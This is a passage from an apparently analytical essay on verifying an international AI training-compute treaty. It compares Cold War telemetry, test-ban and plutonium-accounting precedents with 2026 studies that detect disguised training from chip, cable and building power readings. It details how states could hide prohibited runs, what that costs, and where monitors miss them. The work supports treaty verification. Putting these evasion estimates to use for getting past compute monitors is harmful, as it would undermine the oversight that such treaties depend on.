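The closest thing to a real test of the jamming models is a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over missile telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Engineers need the data to learn how the missile performed. A rival can pick up the same broadcast and use it to estimate, for example, the missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry), which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited.

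### Telemetry and the right to encrypt

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means", meaning their own satellites and antennas, to check each other's compliance. Their treaties forbade interference with those means and deliberate concealment from them. But no treaty defined "national technical means", according to *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

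A common understanding attached to SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This rule was hard to apply because only the side with the key knew what the encrypted channels contained.

A monitor can usually treat encryption as evidence against a state because it is an open refusal to disclose. The SALT II understanding weakened that evidence by making some encryption legal. The Soviet Union also had a lawful reason to encrypt, because data that reveal a missile's throw-weight also help a rival estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. It could therefore claim this reason even when it encrypted data that the treaty required it to leave readable.

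SIPRI reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting in the mid-1970s, when it learned through espionage how much American satellites could collect. This timing fits the linear model, in which a state conceals more when it expects the monitor to rely more on the signal. But a state that only wanted to protect its military secrets would have reacted the same way.

Satellite photography is a more informative comparison because it involves the same two states. Photographs also served both verification and military planning, yet the Soviet Union dropped its objection to them in 1963. A state can block telemetry with just an encryption key or a jamming signal, but to stop a satellite from taking pictures it has to attack the satellite or use elaborate and unreliable camouflage. SIPRI suggests that this difference helps explain why photography became accepted, which matches the model's prediction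 that states conceal more when concealment is easier. However, the Soviet Union also benefited from its own photographic satellites, so the difficulty of concealment was probably not the only reason.

In January 1984, President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the understanding on encryption. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) claimed that the Soviets had encrypted more than 90% of the test data from the SS-X-25 missile to hide that it was a second new type, when SALT II allowed only one. It also claimed they were jamming American satellites during missile tests. The foundation was campaigning for an American anti-satellite weapon at the time, and a year later SIPRI described the jamming reports as unconfirmed.

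### A treaty that outlawed the jamming

START I, signed in 1991, largely stopped distinguishing between acceptable and unacceptable encryption. Article X, as published in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, required each side to take measurements on board during every test flight of a long-range ballistic missile and broadcast all the results. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams that only the tester's own stations could receive, and "encapsulation", or recording data on board and recovering them later. After each flight, the tester also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them.

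Unauthorised encryption was itself a violation, and anyone who received the broadcast could see it, so the United States no longer had to prove that the encryption was hiding a forbidden missile. In the earlier examples, penalties for tampering also worked best when concealment left a trace of its own. The tapes gave the monitor a second copy to compare with its antenna recordings.

Each side could still encrypt or encapsulate data on up to eleven test flights a year, and a flight that used both methods counted twice. The limit was four flights a year for any type of missile tested with a mechanism for releasing several warheads. A state could protect some secrets, but if it tested such a missile ten times in a year, at least six flights had to be readable. An AI treaty could copy this by giving each state a small quota of computing that inspectors may not examine, although a violator would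 presumably use its quota for the prohibited training run.

The tester still decided what to measure, so it could leave out a revealing measurement, but its own engineers would then lose the data too. A state that falsified its telemetry would also lose accurate data unless it kept a true copy, and the ban on encapsulation made keeping one harder. An AI operator that writes a log only for inspectors loses nothing by falsifying it. Records that the operator also needs for billing customers or fixing faults would be more like telemetry, because falsifying them would deprive the operator of accurate data unless it could keep a second set.

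### Telemetry rules during and after New START

The rules became much looser under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported during the negotiations that telemetry was delaying the agreement, because Russia argued that it should no longer have to share the data. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, banned encryption only on launches that a state intended to consider for exchange. On other launches, the state could use any method to deny access to the data.

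A state could therefore choose to share data from its least revealing tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* also reports that the two governments agreed to share data on only one launch each from 2012, whereas START I had required tapes from every test flight.

Even this limited exchange needed continued cooperation. After announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, Russia refused to meet in the commission that set how much data to exchange. According to Inside Defense, the State Department then said that the United States would not provide telemetry unilaterally.

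New START expired in February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that neither side was still bound by any of its obligations, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Since then, no treaty between the United States and Russia has required either country to leave its missile telemetry readable. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, but an informal promise does not replace rules on test data. In November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timeline, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

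The treaty's last three years are hard to explain if inspections alone prevent cheating. Verification was "largely dormant" from 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), yet the State Department estimated in a January 2026 report that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits. American satellites may still have deterred a large build-up, or Russia may not have wanted one. Trump, however, said that the treaty was being "grossly violated".

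### Earthquakes and the 1963 test ban

Background noise can prevent an agreement even if nobody adds it deliberately. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

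Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. A calculation shows why technical evidence still mattered. Suppose a violator carries out five underground tests in a year, and inspectors choose at random among all the tremors that could be tests. Suppose also that an inspection at the right place always finds proof. The tremor counts below are invented.

| Ambiguous tremors in a year, including the five tests | Chance of catching the violator with 3 inspections | Chance with 7 inspections |
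|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43% | 76% |
| 70 | 20% | 42% |
| 200 | 7% | 16% |

Three inspections with 30 ambiguous tremors are about as good as seven inspections with 70. Better seismology could therefore have closed the gap without either side conceding on access. In AI monitoring, a test that reliably cleared most commercial jobs would likewise make each inspection more valuable.

The violator could also weaken a test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. This is a shift in the sense used earlier. Decoupling could work, but how well depended on geology, construction and other traces that the violator might leave. Daley notes that opponents of a test ban could assume that hiding was easy, while supporters could stress its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. The linear model assumes that the monitor knows the cost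 of concealment, but in 1963 that cost was part of the political argument.

The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so four more inspections might not have produced a full ban. When part of an activity is too hard to monitor, governments can still reach an agreement by leaving that part out, as these two did. An AI treaty could similarly exempt small training runs, but this would risk the run-splitting described earlier.

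Scientists kept working on how to detect underground nuclear tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley doubts that an AI agreement could wait that long.

### Civilian cover in biology and plutonium

Unlike earthquakes, civilian cover is something a state can build up. The Soviet Union used Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation, to develop biological weapons while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. This is clear evidence that a state may hide a prohibited programme behind legitimate science. It is weaker evidence on whether monitoring can defeat such cover, because the convention has no inspectorate.

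Iraq also presented its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam as a civilian facility. The equipment had a civilian explanation, but Iraq had imported more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than any plausible civilian use required, and this helped expose the plant. An AI monitor could similarly compare a state's chip purchases with the needs of its known customers. This works best if legal demand is small and predictable. In a country with a huge AI industry, the extra chips bought for a hidden programme could fall within the normal error of demand forecasts.

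That difficulty is easy to calculate in plutonium accounting. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and inspectors compare the amount that enters with the amount that leaves or remains. Their measurements always contain some error, and if the error is a fixed percentage, the amount of plutonium it represents grows with the plant's commercial output.

A hypothetical plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% would have a standard deviation of 80 kg. Under the earlier 3.29 rule, a diversion would have to reach about 263 kg before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate. The IAEA treats roughly 8 kg as the amount at which it can't rule out the possibility of a bomb, so the undetected plutonium could be enough for more than 30 bombs. At a plant that processed 100 kg a year with the same percentage error,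 the detection threshold would be 3.3 kg.

Monthly accounts would lower the figure for the large plant to about 22 kg if the violator took everything in one month. They would help less against a slow diversion hidden by a constant error. To reach 8 kg with annual accounts alone, the plant would need to cut its measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

Likewise, if commercial computing doubled every six months, a monitor relying on national totals would have to halve its percentage error every six months to keep detecting a prohibited training run of the same size.

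### Which technologies states have managed to control

These cases differ in how easily an observer can recognise the prohibited activity and in how much else an inspection would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe build a general theory from those differences in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They call the first distinguishability and judge it by whether military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, follow the same path of development, appear in the same places, and convert quickly from one to the other.

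The second is integration, which is high if a technology is cheap and has many military and civilian uses. As in Coe and Vaynman's account, a monitor needs more access when distinguishability is low, and that access is riskier when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail in the "dead zone" where both problems occur.

They test this on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods because the technology changed. The table counts the outcomes they report for the resulting 29 episodes.

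| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integration | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, high integration | 16 | 16, including 3 imposed on defeated states |
| Hard to distinguish, little integration | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | 5 | 1 |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and the article treats it as partial support for the theory because the convention lacks verification. The other four episodes in the zone involve cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, and space technology after 1970.

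The counts support the claim about distinguishability much better than the claim about integration. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. Among those 11, the difference between 3 out of 6 and 1 out of 5 could easily be luck, since a split at least as favourable to the theory would occur about 35% of the time if integration had no effect.

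The result also depends on a debatable classification. The article gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores (low military integration and high civilian integration) but places only biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemical technology were also placed there, the dead zone would contain 2 agreements in 6 episodes, compared with 2 in 5 for the other hard-to-distinguish technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections even though the chemical industry is part of almost every modern economy. Vaynman and Volpe partly attribute its success to the weapons' narrow military role, and note that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets.

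The histories of individual technologies provide better evidence than the counts. In 1964, the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting their military missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the SALT talks.

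Space technology changed in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It does not provide for inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was harmless, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

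Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with extensive inspections, in 1987, so poor relations cannot fully explain the failures. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could expose sensitive information and create "an unacceptable risk".

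A state may accept inspections of a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart if the technology is relatively isolated, as with nuclear energy. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

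### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that the source code that reveals a system's purpose is opaque, and that governments will not want rivals to examine it because AI will be built into so many military and commercial systems. Their data exclude both AI and components such as microprocessors, so the 29 episodes contain no direct precedent for a limit on computing.

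Their forecast also covers a different kind of treaty from the reference case. They discuss limits on military AI, which would require a monitor to work out what a system is for. The compute limit in the reference case applies to any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so the monitor has to measure the size of the run. That should be easier if the operator cannot disguise the run or split it up.

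Daley places frontier computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster needs a great deal of power, cooling and networking equipment, so it is easier to find than a laboratory with a fermenter. But an inspector there could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

That intermediate position seems right for a state's computing as a whole, but it combines two problems. Finding a very large undeclared cluster is somewhat like finding a missile silo. Recognising a prohibited run in a declared cluster is much harder. It does badly on all four tests of distinguishability, because the chips are identical, the engineering is shared, legal and illegal jobs occupy the same buildings, and an operator can switch between them quickly. Integration is also high, so the reference case appears to belong in the dead zone.

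But a treaty can make permitted equipment easier to distinguish from restricted equipment. Under START I, railcars could remain at an eliminated rail-mobile missile base only if satellites could see that they differed in size from missile launchers and their support cars. The bandwidth limits described earlier would similarly make inference clusters physically different from training clusters. States might resist these limits more, because restricting a growing AI industry would be a larger sacrifice than keeping a few railcars away from a former base.

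As another way out of the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of whether they have it. Monitors would then look for harmful effects, which are easier to see, but they could respond only after the harm had occurred. This approach might suit rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it would not replace a limit on training if a finished model could give its owner a lasting advantage.

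### Cheating and treaties that leave no record

The historical record overrepresents concealment that failed. Suppose one treaty has 10 violations and a 90% detection rate, while another has 30 violations and a 20% detection rate. Historians would find nine violations of the first and six of the second, and might conclude that states had obeyed the second treaty better. This bias is probably worst for civilian cover, because a violation hidden well within legal industry leaves little to discover. Al Hakam is in the record partly because Iraq's imports were hard to explain.

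Visible methods also receive more attention than hidden ones. Soviet telemetry was openly encrypted, so the dispute over it left a record of speeches, reports and treaty clauses. If either side had made small, convincing changes to its test data, there might have been no dispute to study. The telemetry case is therefore good evidence of how states respond to open denial, but weak evidence of how often they secretly alter data.

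Governments tend not to sign agreements that they expect a rival to break unnoticed, so the treaties that exist cover activities that were relatively easy to monitor. Good compliance with missile limits is therefore not a reliable guide to compliance with an AI treaty. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this selection bias by including failed negotiations, such as the anti-satellite talks, but they cannot include proposals that officials dropped before talks began. An absence of talks may also mean only that neither side wanted a limit.

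Their account of failed talks also relies heavily on declassified American documents, which show American fears more clearly than Soviet ones. An American official who opposed a limit for other reasons could have called it unverifiable, since that was easier to defend in public than wanting to keep the weapon.

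## Measurements of hidden AI training

The treaty record leaves out violations that nobody found. Controlled measurements of AI workloads avoid that bias because the researchers ran or simulated the jobs and know which ones were training. Three studies from 2026 measure how often a monitor would recognise training from physical readings, and two of them also measure what an operator gives up by disguising it. The deterrence models had to assume both quantities.

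### Sensors on the chip, the cable and the building

Training leaves physical traces because it does more work on each piece of data than inference does. After a model processes some text, training works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, so training needs roughly three times as much energy for the same text. The chips in a large run also compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which gives the run a rhythm.

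Rahman and Tajdari's June study uses counters built into Nvidia chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, in machines ranging from a laptop to eight-chip data-centre machines, and trained a classifier (a program that learns categories from labelled examples) to recognise training. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second recordings. The counters don't reveal a company's code or data, but the operator controls the hardware they are on. The result therefore applies to a treaty only if tamper-resistant hardware protects both the counters and the software that reports them.

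In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper probe might be enough. But a monitor would need physical access to every chip it measured this way.

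A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter in October. Each simulated data centre ran either one large training job or ordinary inference, alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. Their program finds the large job's rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator hid nothing, the program detected at least 96% of training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed rhythm, fell from 98% to 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter can be basic, but it has to take about two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one a second.

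### Detection of disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari played both violator and monitor for five rounds. In each round they disguised training in new ways and then retrained their classifier on the results. After retraining, it recognised every disguise in its training data. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left out each of 20 families of disguise in turn, and accuracy on the omitted family averaged 92.2%. The classifier did worst on disguises that they designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier.

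| Study | Nothing hidden | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated building | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day |

Detection rates were usually higher than these low figures. In the June study, detection stayed at 99.6% or above for disguised runs on several chips at once, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of their four disguises, even though its training data did not include the disguise being tested. In the October study, detection was at least 95% in 43 of 46 disguised settings.

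These researchers could retrain because they had labelled examples of every disguise. A treaty monitor would get such examples only from violators it had already caught or from its own experiments. Before retraining, the June study's fourth-round classifier caught as little as 6% of training under one of the fifth-round disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the added rule in the September study with one disguise in mind, so the 98% result does not show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

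### From detection rates to correct alarms

In the June study, 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct, partly because more than 60% of the runs were training. Its detection rate was 98.9% and its false-alarm rate was 3.06%. In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters with five violators, those rates would give about 5 true alarms and 30 false ones, so only 14% of alarms would be correct.

Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining many five-minute windows. They give each window a p-value, roughly the share of compliant windows that look at least as suspicious. The test then multiplies together a factor for every window:

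1 / (2√p)

The test raises the alarm when the running product passes 1,000. A window more suspicious than 99% of compliant ones (p = 0.01) multiplies the product by 5, while a median one (p = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.71. An obvious training run can set off the alarm after two windows, but a well-hidden one does so only if its suspicious windows raise the product more than its ordinary ones lower it.

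Over a day, this test caught 87% of the best-hidden runs, at a designed false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. With 1,000 clusters and five violators that all hid this well, 81% of alarms would be correct. That is far better than the June figure, but it assumes the monitor starts the test when the violation starts. A typical compliant window cuts the running total by about 18%, so after a month of compliance, a new violation would have to make up a large deficit. A monitor that restarted the test every day to avoid this would raise about 30 false alarms a month, and the share of correct alarms would fall to 13% if each violator counted once.

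Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would remove nearly all errors that come from chance, but not those with a lasting cause. The October study also tested three other classifiers on five workloads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, including a periodic stream of inference requests. All three classifiers labelled each one as training in at least 97% of recordings. A compliant company with such a workload could set off the alarm day after day until an inspector examined it.

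### The price of hiding

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much disguises slowed the training of 17 models. Throughput fell by between 28.1% and 69.3%, so a run on a fixed number of chips would take 1.39 to 3.26 times as long.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much more computing a disguised run needs to learn as much as an honest one. They trained a small language model with and without disguise, repeating each version three times. One disguise, with which 13% of runs went undetected for a day, needed 93% more computing, or 81% more after the researchers tuned its settings. Another needed 267% more, and within six hours their test had caught every run that used it.

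All of these overheads exceed the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a well-resourced state could accept. A state might still accept them for a decisive advantage. But at the 93% overhead, hiding a run that normally takes a month on 10,000 chips would take nearly two months, or more than 19,000 chips to finish in one month.

### Measured values in the deterrence formula

In the extension of Gan's game, κ is the share of findings that hiding suppresses, and z is the factor by which hiding lengthens the violator's timetable. Hiding benefits the violator only if z(1 − κ) is less than 1. As a rough illustration, κ can be set to 0.13, because 13% of well-hidden runs escaped detection for a day in a test that would catch almost every undisguised run in that time. Hiding then benefits the violator only if z is below 1/0.87, or about 1.15, which means it must lengthen the timetable by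 less than 15%.

With fixed chips, 93% more computing means a z of 1.93, well above that level. To be worthwhile, a disguise has to suppress a larger share of findings than the share of throughput it gives up, which was 28.1% for one disguise and 69.3% for another in the September results. In the worst combination, the disguise that gives up the least throughput would also be the hardest to detect. It would escape detection 52% of the time, so hiding would be worthwhile, but it would no longer be worthwhile if the added rule cut escapes to 2%.

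A violator with spare chips could avoid the delay by using more of them. Then z would be 1, and hiding would be worthwhile under this formula if it suppressed any findings, although the extra chips might themselves attract attention.

The stretch also depends on what the violator is trying to finish. For a single training run, z is 1.93. Gan's follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, so even if the 93% penalty applied to all of its own research, its catch-up time would rise only from 12 months to about 13.7, a z of about 1.14. That is almost exactly the break-even value. The measured penalty would therefore strongly deter a state that needs one large run, but would be less of a deterrent to a state that can mostly copy its rival.

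### Why a one-day escape rate is not a monthly finding rate

The formula assumes that detections occur at random at a steady rate, so any violator that continues long enough is eventually caught. The October results do not follow that pattern. The table shows how many of the 200 best-hidden runs the test caught and how many it would have caught if the first hour's rate had continued.

| Time watched | Runs caught | Caught at a steady rate | Stretch at which hiding stops paying |
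|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 44% | 2.27 |
| 6 hours | 75% | 97% | 1.33 |
| 24 hours | 87% | Over 99.9% | 1.15 |

The last column shows how much the illustration depends on an arbitrary choice. With the one-hour figure, hiding would still be profitable at a stretch of 1.93.

Detection slows down because some runs are easier to detect than others, and the test catches those first. About 26 runs were still undetected after a day. For 25 of them the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them however long it ran. Converting an 87% daily detection rate into a constant monthly rate would give about 62 findings a month, nearly 2,000 times the rate required in Gan's example. It would also wrongly imply that only about 1 run in 455 would go undetected for three days.

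Treating the 13% as violations that the meter never detects is more accurate. With Gan's payoffs, cheating is then worth 1.0 + 0.13 × 2.2, or 1.29, compared with 2.5 for complying. Delay does not affect this calculation, because the meter would miss these runs however long they lasted. Cheating would be worth more than complying only if more than 68% of runs were never detected.

That margin is smaller than it looks, because inspectors still have to confirm an alarm before it counts as a finding. Gan's game requires a 32% chance of a timely finding that the other country believes, so if the meter raises an alarm for 87% of violations, inspectors have to confirm at least 37% of those alarms in time. The response to small runs also has to be quick, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s at half speed takes only about 28 hours, or a little over two days with the 93% penalty.

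The 13% miss rate is also an average over simulated runs whose characteristics the researchers drew at random. A violator would not choose them at random, and the October study assumes the violator knows the detector. If the violator could predict which runs would escape detection, the meter could miss far more than 13% of violations.

### Simulated buildings and a very small model

The October study's model of training power comes from published measurements of chips and data centres. Its creators could check it only roughly against real facilities, because detailed facility data are proprietary. The inference model has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from descriptions of how AI services schedule requests and have not checked it against measured power.

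This matters most for false alarms, because the researchers set the alarm level using simulated inference. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the monitor will have to raise the alarm level and will miss more hidden training. The 0.1% rate also assumes that errors are independent from one window to the next, which would be wrong if a building's background work produced similar readings for weeks, as it could.

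None of the three studies took readings at the scale of a working data centre. The June study used real hardware but at most eight chips at a time, and the September study used only one. Every training recording in the September study contained at least one complete update of the model's weights, whereas a five-second sample of a larger job might not. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on several chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment. Until someone does this in a building that also serves customers, the reported rates are best read as evidence that detection is plausible.

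The 93–267% overhead comes from a model with 30 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained on 400 million tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, that training takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 14 million times less than the treaty limit of 10^24. The researchers also tried a standard formula for training efficiency, which predicted an overhead of 163% where they measured 267%. The same formula gives between 53% and 184%, depending on the training job. Nobody can yet say with confidence what the overhead would be for a frontier model. If it fell below about 15%, even the simple fixed-chip calculation with the one-day escape rate would favour hiding.

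### Permitted training looks the same

All three detectors separate training from other work, but none separates prohibited training from permitted training. This is the most important gap, and it would remain even if they detected training perfectly. They help against commercial cover that disguises training as inference, but not against cover that hides a prohibited run among legal training runs.

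In the simulated data centres, eight small permitted training jobs share only 10% of the peak power, and the large job stands out because it takes the other 90%. A legal run to train a model of nearly the prohibited size would set off the same alarm. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that identifying which job caused the alarm, and how large it was, requires measuring total computing as well as rhythm.

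The detectors are therefore most useful where an operator has declared no large training, because a confirmed training signal there contradicts the declaration, whatever the size of the run. A treaty could make more use of the detectors by requiring companies to keep large training jobs and inference in separate clusters, each with its own meter. Companies would lose some flexibility, since they now move chips between training and inference as demand changes.

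### Declarations, repeated work and compute accounting

For clusters where some training is legal, Baker and colleagues propose that the operator declare its large jobs and prove that the declarations are true and complete. The records would cover the code, data and models, preferably using technology that keeps these confidential.

The monitor can check a declaration, including the declared size of a training run, by re-running part of the job, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Records of how each model was produced would also help. If they show that one job started from weights that another produced, the monitor can add the sizes of the two jobs and compare the total with the treaty limit.

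Compute accounting tests whether the operator's declarations are complete. The monitor adds up the computing in all the confirmed jobs and compares the total with an independent estimate of the cluster's computing, based on power meters, for example. If the cluster appears to have done 90 units of computing and the operator can account for only 85, the other 5 could be a prohibited run. A more accurate estimate reduces the amount of computing an operator can hide.

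Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured that error on an Nvidia A100, a chip from an older generation than the H100. Energy is a poor guide to computing because the energy per operation in their tests varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the type of calculation and the numbers involved. The next table gives the hidden work that a perfect meter could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The last column applies those shares to 10,000 H100s running for a month, assuming both chips behave alike.

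| Evidence | Hidden work, share of capacity | Operations per month |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, theoretical worst case | 116% | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| Power meter, amount shown to be possible | At least 41% | At least 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Power meter with the strictest extra checks | 5.9% | 3.1 × 10^24 |

The worst case can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster type of calculation than the declared work. Even these figures assume that the declared jobs ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. Re-running declared work tests the declaration and, if done under observed conditions, also narrows the range of energy that the work could have used.

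With the strictest checks, the unexplained computing would still be enough for three training runs of 10^24 operations every month. Accounting works better at a higher limit, because a single cluster would need about 32 months to accumulate 10^26 operations within the same margin. But a state with 100 such clusters could reach that total in about ten days if it could combine their work.

### How ready the checks are

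In principle, each of Baker and colleagues' six layers of checks could verify compliance on its own, and a monitor could combine several in case one fails.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | Security flaws, and perhaps the need to replace existing chips |
| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic to compare with declared work | Some versions need redesigned hardware |
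| Power meters and similar sensors | Totals to compare with re-run work | Unsolved tests, and a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no permission | Other countries may be unable to check it |

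The June study's counters depend on the first of these layers, because someone has to secure the chips. This layer may be the hardest to achieve between rivals. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Design flaws in a chip usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one might mean replacing millions of chips. A limited version of the technology is already in use, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

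The September and October studies concern the layer of external sensors, which inspectors could add to existing data centres. Besides the sensors, which are the easier part, both sides would have to develop small clusters that each of them trusts, tamper-proof enclosures, tests that expose code or data made to fool a partial re-run, and better predictions of how much power a given job should draw. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address each obstacle they identified, but they expect both the chip-based and external technical layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

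Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner because they need no new technology. They may also help establish whether a run was meant to stop below the limit, which an engineer is likely to know but the detectors cannot detect. How often engineers would speak up is unknown, and a government running a secret programme would choose its staff with that risk in mind.

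Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is much smaller and would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100s. Even if all the layers worked as planned, they might not reliably catch runs just above the limit.
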